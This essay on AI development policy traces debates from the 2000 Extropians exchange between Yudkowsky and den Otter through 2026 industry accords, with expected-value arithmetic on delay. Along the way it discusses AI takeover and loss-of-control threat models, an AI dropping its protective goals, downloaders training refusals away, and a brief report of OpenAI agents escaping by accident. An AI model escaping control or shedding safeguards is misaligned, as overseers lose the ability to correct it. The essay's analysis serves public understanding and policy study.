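There are at least two explanations for the other five-sixths. Moonshot found hacking material in its general training data and practice tasks, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, so the filter may have missed some. Or the model may have become better at hacking mostly because it became better at programming and at long tasks. If so, better filtering would not help much, and developers could remove the rest only by making the model worse at its ordinary work.

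Removing knowledge from a model is still a stronger safeguard than teaching it to refuse. When British and American government institutes tested the previous model, Kimi K3, it helped with attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Even if a model does refuse, people who download it can often train the refusals away. Restoring missing knowledge would be harder, but someone with enough hacking material and hardware could try.

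Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit rises whenever a closed model becomes better at hacking, so Moonshot can then release a more dangerous open model and still keep its word. The company gave up some hacking ability and perhaps a higher place in the rankings, but it did not slow down. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, the new model scored 61.2 percent, up from its predecessor's 55.95 percent, according to News.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

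China's government had proposed its own narrow ban a week before the release. It would forbid exporting AI technology for generating malware but would not stop developers from building it in China.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Six American companies made looser commitments on 29 September 2026 by signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Each promised internal controls during training and use, an internal team to check that they work, an external auditor, and a review by its board. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from gaining unintended access to other systems.

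Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted that the accord seems to have no legal force and that, by early October, nothing had given the new federal task force a role in enforcing it.

The White House and the companies later added dates. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors, who will work for the companies they check, may start a month before there are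 minimum standards to check against.

The dates still make the accord easier to judge than Foresight's Guidelines, because in February anyone can ask whether a company has an auditor. But the companies gave up little except some privacy, and they can train models as powerful as they like, as fast as they like. Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips, could copy Foresight's idea and sell only to developers who follow the rules, but the four layers include no such condition.

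On 9 November the leaders of France, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Four civil society groups also signed, among them LawZero and SaferAI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). Britain, Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the British, Japanese and US governments did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

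ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports the signatories' promise that developers will disclose their models' known abilities and risks, let qualified outsiders test the models, and set up ways to shut them down. The tests will focus particularly on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and non-sensitive results will go into a public collection. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders.

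The French safety group CeSIA thought the Call was too weak. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), it commits signatories to outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the text but told Global News that such promises never work without regulators to follow them up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

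The promise of a shutdown mechanism comes closest to Merkle's design, since someone outside the machine could stop it. This safeguard is useful for a closed model that runs only on its maker's computers, but much less useful for the open-weight models that Mistral AI publishes, because the company can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by expressing a shared interest in AI that is safe and "widely available to all". Its purpose was not to slow AI, though outside tests could still lead to a delay if they found something alarming enough. Neither the Call nor the White House accord specifies a test result that would oblige a company to stop, so each company would decide for itself how to respond to a bad one.

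## Yudkowsky's plan to build superintelligence first, and den Otter's case for waiting, 2000

Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible, whereas Joy, Kurzweil and the drafters of the Foresight Guidelines all wanted to restrict some kind of technology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he argued that a war fought with nanotechnology would probably destroy humanity unless somebody first built a superhuman AI able to prevent it. He therefore treated the expected arrival of nanotechnology as the deadline for building one. In March 2000 he defended this view on the Extropians list against D. den Otter, who wanted to keep such an AI as a last resort.

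### The nanotechnology deadline

Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the "current rate", meaning that work on it continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies came first and sped it up. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. For nanotechnology, he started from a prediction by Drexler, whom *Wired* had quoted in 1995 as expecting it in 2015, and chose an earlier date after reports of laboratory breakthroughs and large investments. He called his numbers best guesses and did not explain most of them.

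On these dates the world would have nanotechnology for ten years before it had AI. Yudkowsky expected powerful organisations to develop the weapons as fast as they could, try to keep everyone else from getting them, and use any lead for blackmail or attack. He found the exact course of events hard to picture, but thought most people on Earth would probably be casualties and all life in the Solar System might end.

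To build superintelligence first, Yudkowsky wanted to finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. That meant developing AI ten to fifteen years earlier than expected, which he considered possible because investment could speed up AI research relatively easily. Uploading would have had to arrive thirty years early, and he thought it much harder to accelerate.

His estimates also explain why 2005 would have been better. In one version, he gave nanotechnology a 65 percent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015. If the remaining 35 percent was split evenly between earlier and later dates, nanotechnology had about a one-in-six chance of arriving before 2007, in which case an AI due in 2010 would be too late.

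Yudkowsky's plan began with programmers creating a new programming language and a debugger that could understand the code it checked. Businesses would adopt these tools to save money on software, an industry would grow up around them, and the tools would improve until one of them could redesign itself. He thought the project could begin with about 100,000 dollars, with 300,000 available so that it could survive for three years. Timelines records that by 1 September 2000 he had marked large parts of the document obsolete, though the argument about the deadline did not depend on those parts. He now expected a private research team to build the seed AI with fewer resources, and thought the industry might be unnecessary.

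Yudkowsky also planned for nanotechnology arriving first. Some people would then have to survive in space stations, and programmers should have a crude seed AI ready to run on the much faster computers that nanotechnology would make possible. He also considered a nuclear war, which he thought would probably leave survivors and set civilisation back by ten to fifty years. Humanity would then face "pretty much the same situation" again. Such a delay is nearly useless, because people spend it recovering instead of preparing.

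### Opposing regulation

Yudkowsky wanted supporters of the Singularity to oppose attempts to regulate AI. He did not expect a complete ban in the United States unless the subject became a major public issue, and thought bans on government funding or rules requiring disclosure were more likely. He also considered working outside such rules if governments adopted them.

Yudkowsky's opposition follows from the deadline. A law that slowed AI but left nanotechnology alone would have lengthened the period in which the world had the weapons without the AI that was supposed to control them. But a law that slowed nanotechnology would have shortened that period, and on his own dates a delay of a little over ten years would have put AI first. He also doubted such laws more generally, writing that when dealing with a large group of people, you should assume that at least one will do the thing you are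 worried about. That rule is sensible, but it is just as worrying for AI, since it implies that somebody will build an AI carelessly.

The public had little part in the plan. Yudkowsky thought the easiest and safest path required that nobody outside a technically minded minority hear about the Singularity or believe in it. He thought this was probably impossible, and he recognised that leaving people out raised an ethical question. He understated that question, because by his own estimate the machine might kill everyone, so six billion people would have run that risk, almost all of them without knowing it.

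### Nanowar against Singularity, in numbers

In an appendix, Yudkowsky explained how he chose between actions. For each action, one estimates the probability of every possible future, multiplies each probability by how good or bad that future would be, and adds up the results. In his example, action 1 has a 30 percent chance of leading to nanowar and a 50 percent chance of leading to the Singularity. For action 2, the chances are 20 percent and 45 percent.

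He did not finish the calculation, because he gave the futures no values. If the Singularity is worth 1, nanowar is worth −*v*, and everything else is worth 0, then action 1 is worth 0.5 − 0.3*v* and action 2 is worth 0.45 − 0.2*v*. Action 1 makes the Singularity more likely, but it is the better choice only if *v* is below 0.5, meaning that nanowar is less than half as bad as the Singularity is good.

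The answer changes if the Singularity itself may go badly. If it has an even chance of going well and is otherwise as bad as nanowar, Action 1 is better only if *v* is below 0.2. An advocate of speed would therefore have to believe that human extinction is less than a fifth as bad as a good Singularity is good.

Action 1 leaves a 20 percent chance of a future with neither nanowar nor Singularity, which counts as 0, and action 2 leaves a 35 percent chance. Yudkowsky thought this state could not last, because life as people knew it would end "either when we blow ourselves up or invent better minds". If he was right, these futures eventually end in one or the other. Let *r* be the share of them that end in a Singularity. The total chance of a Singularity is then 50 + 20*r* percent under action 1 and 45 + 35*r* percent under action 2. Action 2 is better whenever *r* is above one third, however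 bad nanowar is. So the slower action can be the better choice even if either nanowar or a Singularity must eventually come.

Yudkowsky said he never did this arithmetic. He thought estimates within a factor of ten were enough, and warned that if small changes in them altered the advice, the method was the wrong one. His example fails this test because its two actions differ by only five and ten percentage points. Most realistic choices about delay would probably fail it too.

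### Two men and a coin flip

On 12 March, in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) reopened an argument that he and den Otter had carried on in very long messages some months before. He wanted to build an AI more powerful than anyone else, which he called a "Sysop" after the system operator who runs a shared computer. It would let people do almost anything they liked, including uploading and improving themselves, but would stop them from harming one another.

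Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop. Yudkowsky replied that he had considered letting the programmers override it but decided against this, because he thought the anxiety caused by planning an override outweighed the danger of going without one. The programmers would "just have to get it right the first time". This is startling given the points of agreement with den Otter that he listed in the same message. Both thought the motives of an advanced AI were "a coinflip", and that it might be nice or might wipe everyone out. They also agreed that nobody could force such a mind to behave, even by writing its source code, and that nobody knew whether it would keep the goals its makers gave it or acquire its own.

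Den Otter therefore concluded that people should leave AI alone as long as they had any other hope. He argued that nanotechnology and uploading were tools, but that a superhuman AI would have a mind of its own, and switching one on was "Russian roulette". He would do it only if there was nothing left to lose, for example if gray goo was already eating the planet. He thought Yudkowsky was welcome to continue his research, but should hold off on the final steps until it was certain that uploading and escape into space would not work in time.

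Den Otter's alternative was to perfect uploading on rodents, dogs and monkeys, and then upload a group of people all at once, using computers too simple to have aims of their own. The group's members could leave in separate spacecraft or share one computer. He thought this was "just fancy neurosurgery" and that smart people could manage it without an advanced AI.

Yudkowsky's main objection, a good one, was that an uploaded human who can improve their own mind is also a superhuman intelligence that nobody can control, so den Otter would be replacing one gamble with many. Den Otter accepted that humans could not be trusted either, and even thought that all such minds would wipe out the rest of humanity if that was the logical thing to do. He preferred to be one of them, and called the disagreement partly one of "egoism" against "altruism". This seriously weakens his case as advice to anyone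 else, because other people have no reason to support a delay that ends with a few uploaded people in charge.

Uploading first might not have gained much time. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected a sharp transition to a world dominated by uploads. Uploads could copy themselves quickly and cheaply, so wages would fall and evolution would favour those who valued life even when it was hard or short, though total wealth should rise. Such a population could also include a great many AI researchers, so the last resort might arrive soon after the uploading that was meant to make it unnecessary.

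### The 30 percent that came out of thin air

On 14 March Yudkowsky told the list to forget instincts and emotions and compare the odds. He gave a Sysop at least a 30 percent chance of working, and uploading without a Sysop at most a 0.1 percent chance of working for any given person. When den Otter asked the next day how he had got these figures, Yudkowsky admitted that he had pulled the 30 percent "out of thin air". He had got the 0.1 percent by supposing that a thousand people upload and then fight until only one is left.

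Three days later Yudkowsky defended a range instead of a single figure. He wrote that a probability of success above 70 percent was unjustifiable, partly because of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations. He considered a probability below 10 percent unjustifiable too, because it would require knowing for certain that an AI would pick up hostile goals or that its makers could not give it stable ones, and nobody knew either.

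This last step is wrong. If success requires four independent things to go right, and each has an even chance, the overall probability is about 6 percent, even though nobody knows much about any of the four. Yudkowsky also did not apply his rule to uploading. Nobody had definite knowledge of how a thousand uploaded people would treat one another, so by the same reasoning their chances should not have been as low as 0.1 percent.

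Den Otter wrote that if people insisted on building a Sysop, they should build between three and ten and let them vote, like the multiple computers that fly a passenger jet. But voting helps when each computer is usually right. If each of three AIs has an independent 50 percent chance of being safe, the chance that at least two are safe is also 50 percent. With Yudkowsky's figure of 30 percent, the chance of a safe majority falls to about 22 percent.

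Den Otter did better on a question that later became central, whether an AI would treat people as a threat. He argued that any mind with goals has to stay alive to pursue them, that staying alive requires controlling its surroundings, and that other intelligent beings threaten that control. Yudkowsky called this argument "simply bankrupt". He said an AI whose goal was to protect people would be stupid to destroy them as a threat to that goal, and that the selfish bias den Otter feared was a product of human evolution. Yudkowsky's reply is right about an AI that keeps the goal of protecting people. But den Otter answered that a glitch, or something nobody yet understood, might make the AI drop that goal, and then nothing in its reasoning would stop it from destroying people.

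### Persuading scientists, or banning debuggers

Yudkowsky had said den Otter wanted to outlaw AI. Den Otter denied it, writing that "outlawing never stopped anything" and that he had meant AI should be "curbed", not necessarily by the state. Asked how, he suggested that concerned people approach the scientists most likely to succeed, along with their funders, and explain what might happen. He thought most of them were "just a bit naive and misguided" and would listen to reason. They might then settle on a compromise such as mass uploading with the help of weak AI. He hinted at coercion if persuasion failed.

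Something close to the first part of this proposal has since happened, with mixed results. Yudkowsky spent years warning scientists and investors about AI. According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, he introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and Sam Altman has called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". People who heard that superhuman AI would be enormously powerful and might go wrong often decided that they should be the ones to build it. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* distinguished Yudkowsky's attempt to build a safe AI from his loud warnings about the danger, which also made more people notice AI. Den Otter's method would also have risked drawing attention to AI, even if he had never wanted to build anything. By 2026, however, the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI were calling for a slowdown, which they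 might not have done if nobody had explained the danger to them.

Dan Fabulich, another member of the list, asked what a ban would forbid. Yudkowsky's plan began with a better programming language and a good debugger, so he asked whether the law would ban all debuggers, only smart ones, or compilers that improve themselves. Fabulich added that once computers were big enough, people could run a brute-force search for an AI.

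Drexler had made the same complaint in 1986 about defining AI, but Fabulich's examples are better. A programmer going step by step from a debugger to a seed AI never does anything that looks dangerous. The tools that write most of Anthropic's code in 2026 are, in effect, very smart debuggers.

Den Otter's remark about brute force has also held up. Yudkowsky had written that building a mind was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", and he expected to need brilliant programmers. Training a large neural network is much closer to an automatic search than to the hand-built design he had in mind. This helps the case for regulation, because inspectors are more likely to find a large data centre than a self-improving AI being built in a basement, as Yudkowsky had described.

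### How good a delay has to be

Yudkowsky gave den Otter several reasons not to wait. Another country might start a nanowar, a ban might delay the Sysop until it was too late, or programmers might have to switch it on untested with missiles already in the air. He also noted that about 150,000 people were dying every day, and he hoped the AI would save them. Den Otter agreed that these risks were real, but asked for evidence that a Sysop was the answer.

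Neither man worked out how much good a delay would have to do. The test that follows is not from their exchange, and its percentages are only illustrative. Let *a* and *b* again be the risks of disaster from AI now and after a delay, but replace the single figure *w* for other disasters that the AI would have prevented with a yearly chance, *h*. If the delay lasts *T* years, waiting pays if

(1 − *h*)^*T* × (1 − *b*) > 1 − *a*.

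If AI is a coin flip, *a* is 50 percent. The table shows how low the wait must bring the risk from AI.

| Yearly risk of another disaster | After 10 years, AI risk must be below | After 20 years, AI risk must be below |
|---|---|---|
| **5 percent** | 16.5 percent | Waiting never pays |
| **1 percent** | 44.7 percent | 38.9 percent |
| **0.1 percent** | 49.5 percent | 49.0 percent |

If other disasters have a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, humanity has only about a 36 percent chance of surviving twenty years. Waiting that long is then worse than flipping the coin, even if AI becomes perfectly safe. On Yudkowsky's dates, uploading was twenty years further off than AI, so den Otter would have had to wait roughly that long. Den Otter's case therefore fails at 5 percent a year. At 1 percent, it succeeds as long as uploading first would bring the total danger below 39 percent.

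The yearly risk would rise sharply once nanotechnology made nanowar possible. If Yudkowsky's dates were right, the world would be fairly safe until about 2010 and very dangerous after that. He therefore had good reason to finish by then, but less reason to finish much earlier.

The same calculation can include the daily deaths. At 150,000 a day, about 55 million people die in a year, or roughly 0.9 percent of the six billion alive in 2000. For those people, ordinary death has much the same effect as an *h* of 0.9 percent. With no other dangers, a ten-year wait would save more of them than it lost if it brought the risk from AI below about 45 percent. This estimate is generous to Yudkowsky because it assumes that a successful AI would end death at once. The deaths count against waiting, but a modest improvement in safety would outweigh them.

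Doubts about AI strengthen the case for waiting. If a Sysop has a 30 percent chance of working, the risk from AI, *a*, is 70 percent, and a ten-year wait at a yearly risk of 5 percent is worthwhile if it brings *a* below 50 percent. Yudkowsky argued for speed, but the odds he gave should have made him much more interested in delay.

Yudkowsky's position was still consistent, because he doubted that waiting would improve the odds. In March 2000 he believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind might discover an objective morality, if there was one, and adopt it whatever its programmers had intended. He told den Otter that neither of them had "any influence whatsoever" on how that turned out. To the extent that this is true, waiting adds other dangers without reducing the risk from AI. He thought people would have to face that risk eventually, and that the sooner they did, the less likely something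 else was to kill them first. Den Otter thought objective morality was wild speculation, but he did not explain how a delay would make AI safer, and he hoped never to need AI.

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, says in its own history that its original goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". According to the same account, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that giving such an AI human values would be a problem, and most of the institute's research turned to that.

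In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he dates the change to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would have done if they had worked. He had already accepted that an AI's friendliness needed attention, but he had not really believed that the project could fail, and he compares himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons for rejecting his old arguments for "full speed". He had been comparing his project with its rivals, but he now thought that even the best available project could produce an unsafe AI. He had also treated his ignorance as an excuse. Because he did not know what would go wrong, he had felt free to suppose that things might go right. He decided that the only rule that could have saved him was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

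Taken literally, this rule would forbid almost everything, including waiting, since nobody knows positively that waiting is safe. It makes more sense as a claim that only a tiny fraction of possible AI designs would be good for people, which Yudkowsky had come to believe. If so, somebody who builds an AI without understanding it has much worse than even odds of getting a good one, and time spent on understanding can greatly reduce the risk. That makes *b* much smaller than *a*, which he had not thought possible in March 2000.

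Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who solved friendliness first would probably not be the first to build one. Another reader replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know the destination is good. Both were right, and together their points lead people from careful research to regulation, because a careful project can take its time only if the others have to wait too.

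Yudkowsky did not take that step for a long time. In Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* (2016), he imagined a well-paid research project on an island, where people could work on AI without publishing results that brought the end of the world closer. He still agreed with Fabulich about bans, as he had in the Extropians exchange, and did not see how any reasonable law could delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous".

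MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for the eventual shift. The institute had become more pessimistic about anyone learning to align AI in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop its development "for a very long time". The success of ChatGPT had started a much wider discussion of the danger, and MIRI's leaders found politicians and the public more willing to listen than expected. They still thought a halt unlikely, but turned to it because every other option looked worse.

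In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, every person on Earth will die. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the default outcome is that people lose control of the machine. The publisher describes the book as a call for "an immediate halt". That December MIRI (2025) wrote that stopping the race would require international coordination, for which its researchers had already drafted a treaty on computing power.

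On this estimate of the danger, a delay is very easy to justify. If AI now carries a 95 percent risk, a thirty-year wait with a 1 percent yearly risk of some other disaster improves the odds of survival as long as it brings the risk from AI below about 93 percent. The case for delay therefore depends almost entirely on whether the estimate is right, and Yudkowsky's own argument from 2000 counts against it. He said then that putting the chance of success below 10 percent would require definite knowledge that nobody had. He could answer that this argument was faulty, which it was, and that people have learned a lot since then. But much of what they have learned is that they cannot see how their AI systems work, which is better evidence that an AI might go wrong than that it almost certainly will.

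Yudkowsky has also moved closer to den Otter's view of what should come first. By early 2024, he and Soares thought people should first make human minds more capable, perhaps by uploading, and leave AI alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Their goal was everyone's survival, whereas den Otter had wanted uploading first for the sake of his own.

### The deadline that passed

By 2026 there had been no nanowar, since nobody had built the assemblers it would require. AI came first without anyone having to race nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's date of 2020 for AI was much closer than his date of 2010 for nanotechnology, and his plan depended on the gap between them. If someone had carried it out successfully, humanity would have faced a coin flip by 2010 to avoid a nanowar that still hadn't happened by 2026.

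The quarter-century since then was a delay that nobody chose. Daniel Ust had pointed out in March 2000 that an economic downturn or a fruitless line of research could slow AI without any law, and AI researchers struggled for years to make progress. Surviving that long does not prove that the wait was safe, because even with a yearly risk of 5 percent, humanity would have had about a 26 percent chance of getting through twenty-six years. The absence of assemblers is stronger evidence, because it means that the risk Yudkowsky feared most was close to zero throughout.

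Critics of Yudkowsky's warnings about AI point out that he was very confident of an approaching nanotechnology catastrophe once before, described it in similar language, and was wrong. He has disowned nearly everything he wrote in those years, which is fair enough, but this does not show that his judgement of deadlines has improved. The comparison is weaker because nanotechnology of Drexler's kind hardly advanced after 2000, while AI has gone from chess to proving famous theorems. Acting on a false alarm about superintelligence would also do less harm, since it would mean giving up the benefits for a time, whereas acting on a false alarm about nanotechnology would have meant rushing into a danger that could kill everyone.

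Those benefits could be large, as Max More reminded him in January 2026. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who favours building AI, reports an online debate between Yudkowsky and three old friends from the Extropians list: More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. More argued, as he had before, that AI could help to prevent deaths from ageing. Yudkowsky had made the same point himself when he cited 150,000 deaths a day, and More was now using it against him. Others warned of the existential risk of not building AI and preferred many imperfect layers of protection to demanding perfect safety.

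Yudkowsky defended a treaty like MIRI's, backed by the threat of bombing data centres. He would count the treaty as a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war. In the calculation above, such a war would add to *h*, and so would the chance that it turned nuclear. If AI is as dangerous as he now believes, the treaty could be worth that risk. At the odds he quoted to den Otter in 2000, a treaty that added several percentage points a year to the danger of nuclear war might be worse than no treaty.

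## Regulation, relinquishment and selective support compared, 2001 to 2003

A year after his argument with den Otter, Yudkowsky compared the policy options more systematically. A chapter of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) marks regulation and relinquishment each with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. Selective support means choosing the technology that ought to arrive first and speeding up its development.

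Yudkowsky started from the claim that society never goes back twenty years or even stands still, so people can only choose between changes. This premise rules out a permanent halt without arguing against it, but still allows a delay, because slowing one technology while others advance is also a choice between changes.

### When Friendly AI should arrive

Yudkowsky asked whether Friendly AI should come early or late compared with nanotechnology, computing power, unfriendly AI and public awareness of the subject.

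He still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, because a Friendly AI could design defences and refuse to design weapons, while safe nanotechnology would do much less to make AI safe. He also thought AI was the less dangerous of the two, but called that "logically beside the point", because what mattered was how much success with one would reduce the risk from the other.

If AI is very dangerous, even a small reduction in its risk can be a good reason for developing another technology first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI carries an 80 percent risk and nanotechnology a 20 percent risk, and that success with AI would remove the risk from nanotechnology. If AI comes first, humanity has a 20 percent chance of surviving both. If nanotechnology comes first and lowers the risk from AI to 75 percent, the chance is also 20 percent.

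Growing computing power was another reason he wanted to hurry. Faster computers make an AI easier to build, because brute force can replace insight, but he didn't think they made good goals any easier to design. He reasoned that anyone clever enough to build an AI on the computers of 2001 would probably be clever enough to make it Friendly. As computers improved, less gifted people would be able to build an AI but not to make it Friendly. Eventually any good hacker might build an AI, or one might appear by accident. He therefore concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after AI first became possible.

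This argument counts only what time does to hardware, and leaves out what researchers might learn about goals in the meantime.

On unfriendly AI, Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the system, so a careful project wouldn't fall far behind a careless one. He made an exception for a world with far more computing power than an AI needs. Developers could then breed AIs by trial and selection instead of designing them. Most of the work would go into making the AIs Friendly, so a project that skipped it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects under those conditions, but not a hundred. If each project independently has a 95 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all are careful is about 60 percent for ten projects and less than 1 percent for a hundred.

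Yudkowsky's exception describes the AI of 2026 better than his main case does, because training a large model is close to an automatic search. For that situation, he offered only the hope that every fairly competent project would be careful. A rule that binds all of them is an obvious alternative, so his own analysis supports regulation more than the minus sign he gave it suggests.

He did propose building one kind of delay into the AI itself. In a "controlled ascent", the AI would count its improvements to itself and stop after 50,000 that no programmer had checked. But he wanted the process to be fast enough that careless rivals would gain no significant advantage, so competition would have limited even this delay.

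Public awareness could help or harm. Public approval would speed up AI compared with other technologies and might bring donations to nonprofit projects. Public fear would slow AI research much more than the growth of computing power, and he expected it to produce bad laws.

### The reasons for the plus and the minuses

Yudkowsky opposed regulation mainly because he expected lawmakers to enforce the wrong theory. Every proposal he had heard involved some "unbreakable" restraint, like Asimov's laws of robotics. He thought an AI that no longer wanted to be Friendly was already a lost cause, so rules about restraints would draw attention away from its goals. He also thought official backing for any theory, including his own, would delay the search for a better one.

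He granted that a review board could do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, but he feared the chaos it would cause in all the others. He may have underrated the benefit, because if one careless project is enough to kill everyone, stopping it could be worth a lot of chaos elsewhere.

His other objection was that inspectors could not verify compliance. They could check whether a replicator's blueprint was encrypted, as the Foresight Guidelines recommended, but not whether an AI's programmers had been honest with themselves about its goals. He compared such a law to one requiring modular code, under which programmers who didn't understand modularity would write code that only looked modular. He didn't believe anyone could write a law that a court could apply objectively and that would guarantee a Friendly AI. This is probably true, but a law can reduce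 risk without guaranteeing safety, as speed limits do.

He opposed relinquishment and objected to Joy's use of the word "we". If humanity were united enough to give up AI, he wrote, it could end world hunger a lot more easily. The United States and most other countries might ban AI, but computing power would keep growing and bring it within reach of countries that refused, then of small groups, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". He suggested that anyone who hoped to stop the growth of computing power as well should first abolish nuclear weapons as a test case. Abolishing nuclear weapons is harder in one respect, because governments would have to surrender weapons they already have, while nobody yet has a superintelligence.

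Yudkowsky accepted that a ban might keep something like human cloning rare, but he thought AI and nanotechnology were different because a single group that developed either could change the whole world. He also predicted that supporters of relinquishment would not plan for failure, and so would not notice if they had merely handed the lead to less careful people.

He thought selective support was better because it needs no majority. A ban does nothing until its supporters are strong enough to pass it, but every researcher or donor who backs a technology helps a little. The Singularity Institute was running its own Friendly AI project, urging other projects to take Friendliness seriously, and spreading the theory.

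Selective support loses much of this advantage if a single careless project can cause the disaster. Supporters might persuade nine of the ten leading developers and still die because of the tenth. The policy also assumes that people can speed up Friendly AI without speeding up AI that isn't Friendly. Research on AI goals comes close to meeting this condition, but encouraging people to build AI does not, as the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI suggests.

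### "Keeping AI at bay"

On 30 April 2001, Yudkowsky and Leitl argued about superhuman AI in an email thread called "Keeping AI at bay". Leitl thought that even a modest chance of catastrophe made it a terrible idea, and wrote, "Relinquishment, shmerlinquishment, just hold the horses until we're ready." Yudkowsky thought that fear of extinction made people bad at comparing risks.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody can eliminate existential risk, only reduce it. He compared two policies. The first has a 1 percent chance of avoiding all risk and a 99 percent chance of leading to a 60 percent risk of extinction, for example because a rogue group builds AI in secret. The second accepts a 20 percent risk. The first policy's total risk is 59.4 percent, almost three times as high as the second's. But someone who regards a 60 percent risk and a 20 percent risk as equally disastrous will choose the first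 policy, because it offers the only chance of avoiding all risk. He called this "the basic emotional driver" behind Joy's proposal. The policy chapter makes the same point using a 90 percent risk instead of 60 percent.

The arithmetic is correct, and it is a good warning against judging a policy only by its best outcome. But Yudkowsky offered no evidence that Joy reasoned this way, and his conclusion depends on the numbers he chose. If a failed attempt at restraint leads to a 60 percent risk, restraint needs better than a two-thirds chance of success to beat the 20 percent risk of going ahead, but if failure leads to only a 25 percent risk, it needs a chance of just over one in five. If going ahead carries a 70 percent risk, which matches the 30 percent chance of success that Yudkowsky had given a Sysop a year earlier, even the policy with a 1 percent chance of success is better.

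His example also leaves out what Leitl had asked for, a delay that ends when people are ready. Yudkowsky, who had explained why slowing down would increase the risk, told Leitl to explain in at least as much detail why it would reduce it. When the writer Damien Broderick asked what being ready meant, Leitl answered the next day that it meant being less vulnerable. He feared a sudden, explosive AI because hardware was improving much faster than human programmers could make use of it, which left more and more unused power for an AI to exploit. That is a good reason to worry, but it supports Yudkowsky's side, because the unused power would keep growing during any delay that did not also slow hardware.

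### Hibbard's case for politics

On 9 May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, attacked two of the policy chapter's claims. The first was that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and the second was that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle Friendliness well. He answered the second by arguing that researchers would not be in charge. The most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", and those organisations would choose the AIs' goals, which would be profit for companies and political and military power for governments. He thought only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone's interests, through an agency that monitored AI development and enforced rules.

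Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who could give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it fair ones, and that people without that skill who fought over whose values to use were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

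The events of 2026 support some of what each man said. OpenAI's agents escaped by accident, not through a corporate plot, but commercial pressure affects how much trouble a company takes to avoid accidents. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one its chief executive wants the law to require, is the kind of compromise that Hibbard expected. He was also right about the computers. Many of the brightest researchers at the leading companies signed a letter asking the government for help, so they evidently didn't think their own good sense was enough.

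Yudkowsky also rejected six beliefs about AI that he thought Hibbard's plan required. They included the beliefs that AIs would improve gradually and at about the same rate everywhere, and that officials could tell whether a design was safe by looking at it. Hibbard denied holding some of these beliefs and said he had never called safe AI easy. He noted that officials already regulate nuclear power stations, and that Americans had stopped building new ones because of doubts about their safety.

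Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought most of the disagreement was about how fast AI would improve. Regulation and careful review might help if AI improved gradually, but not if one program suddenly improved itself far beyond human ability. Hibbard expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, and the Singularity to come years or decades after them. He predicted that governments would not regulate seriously until machines surprised people with their intelligence, and that governments would still have time to act then. This has been a good forecast so far, since the first laws on advanced AI came within a few years of fluent chatbots.

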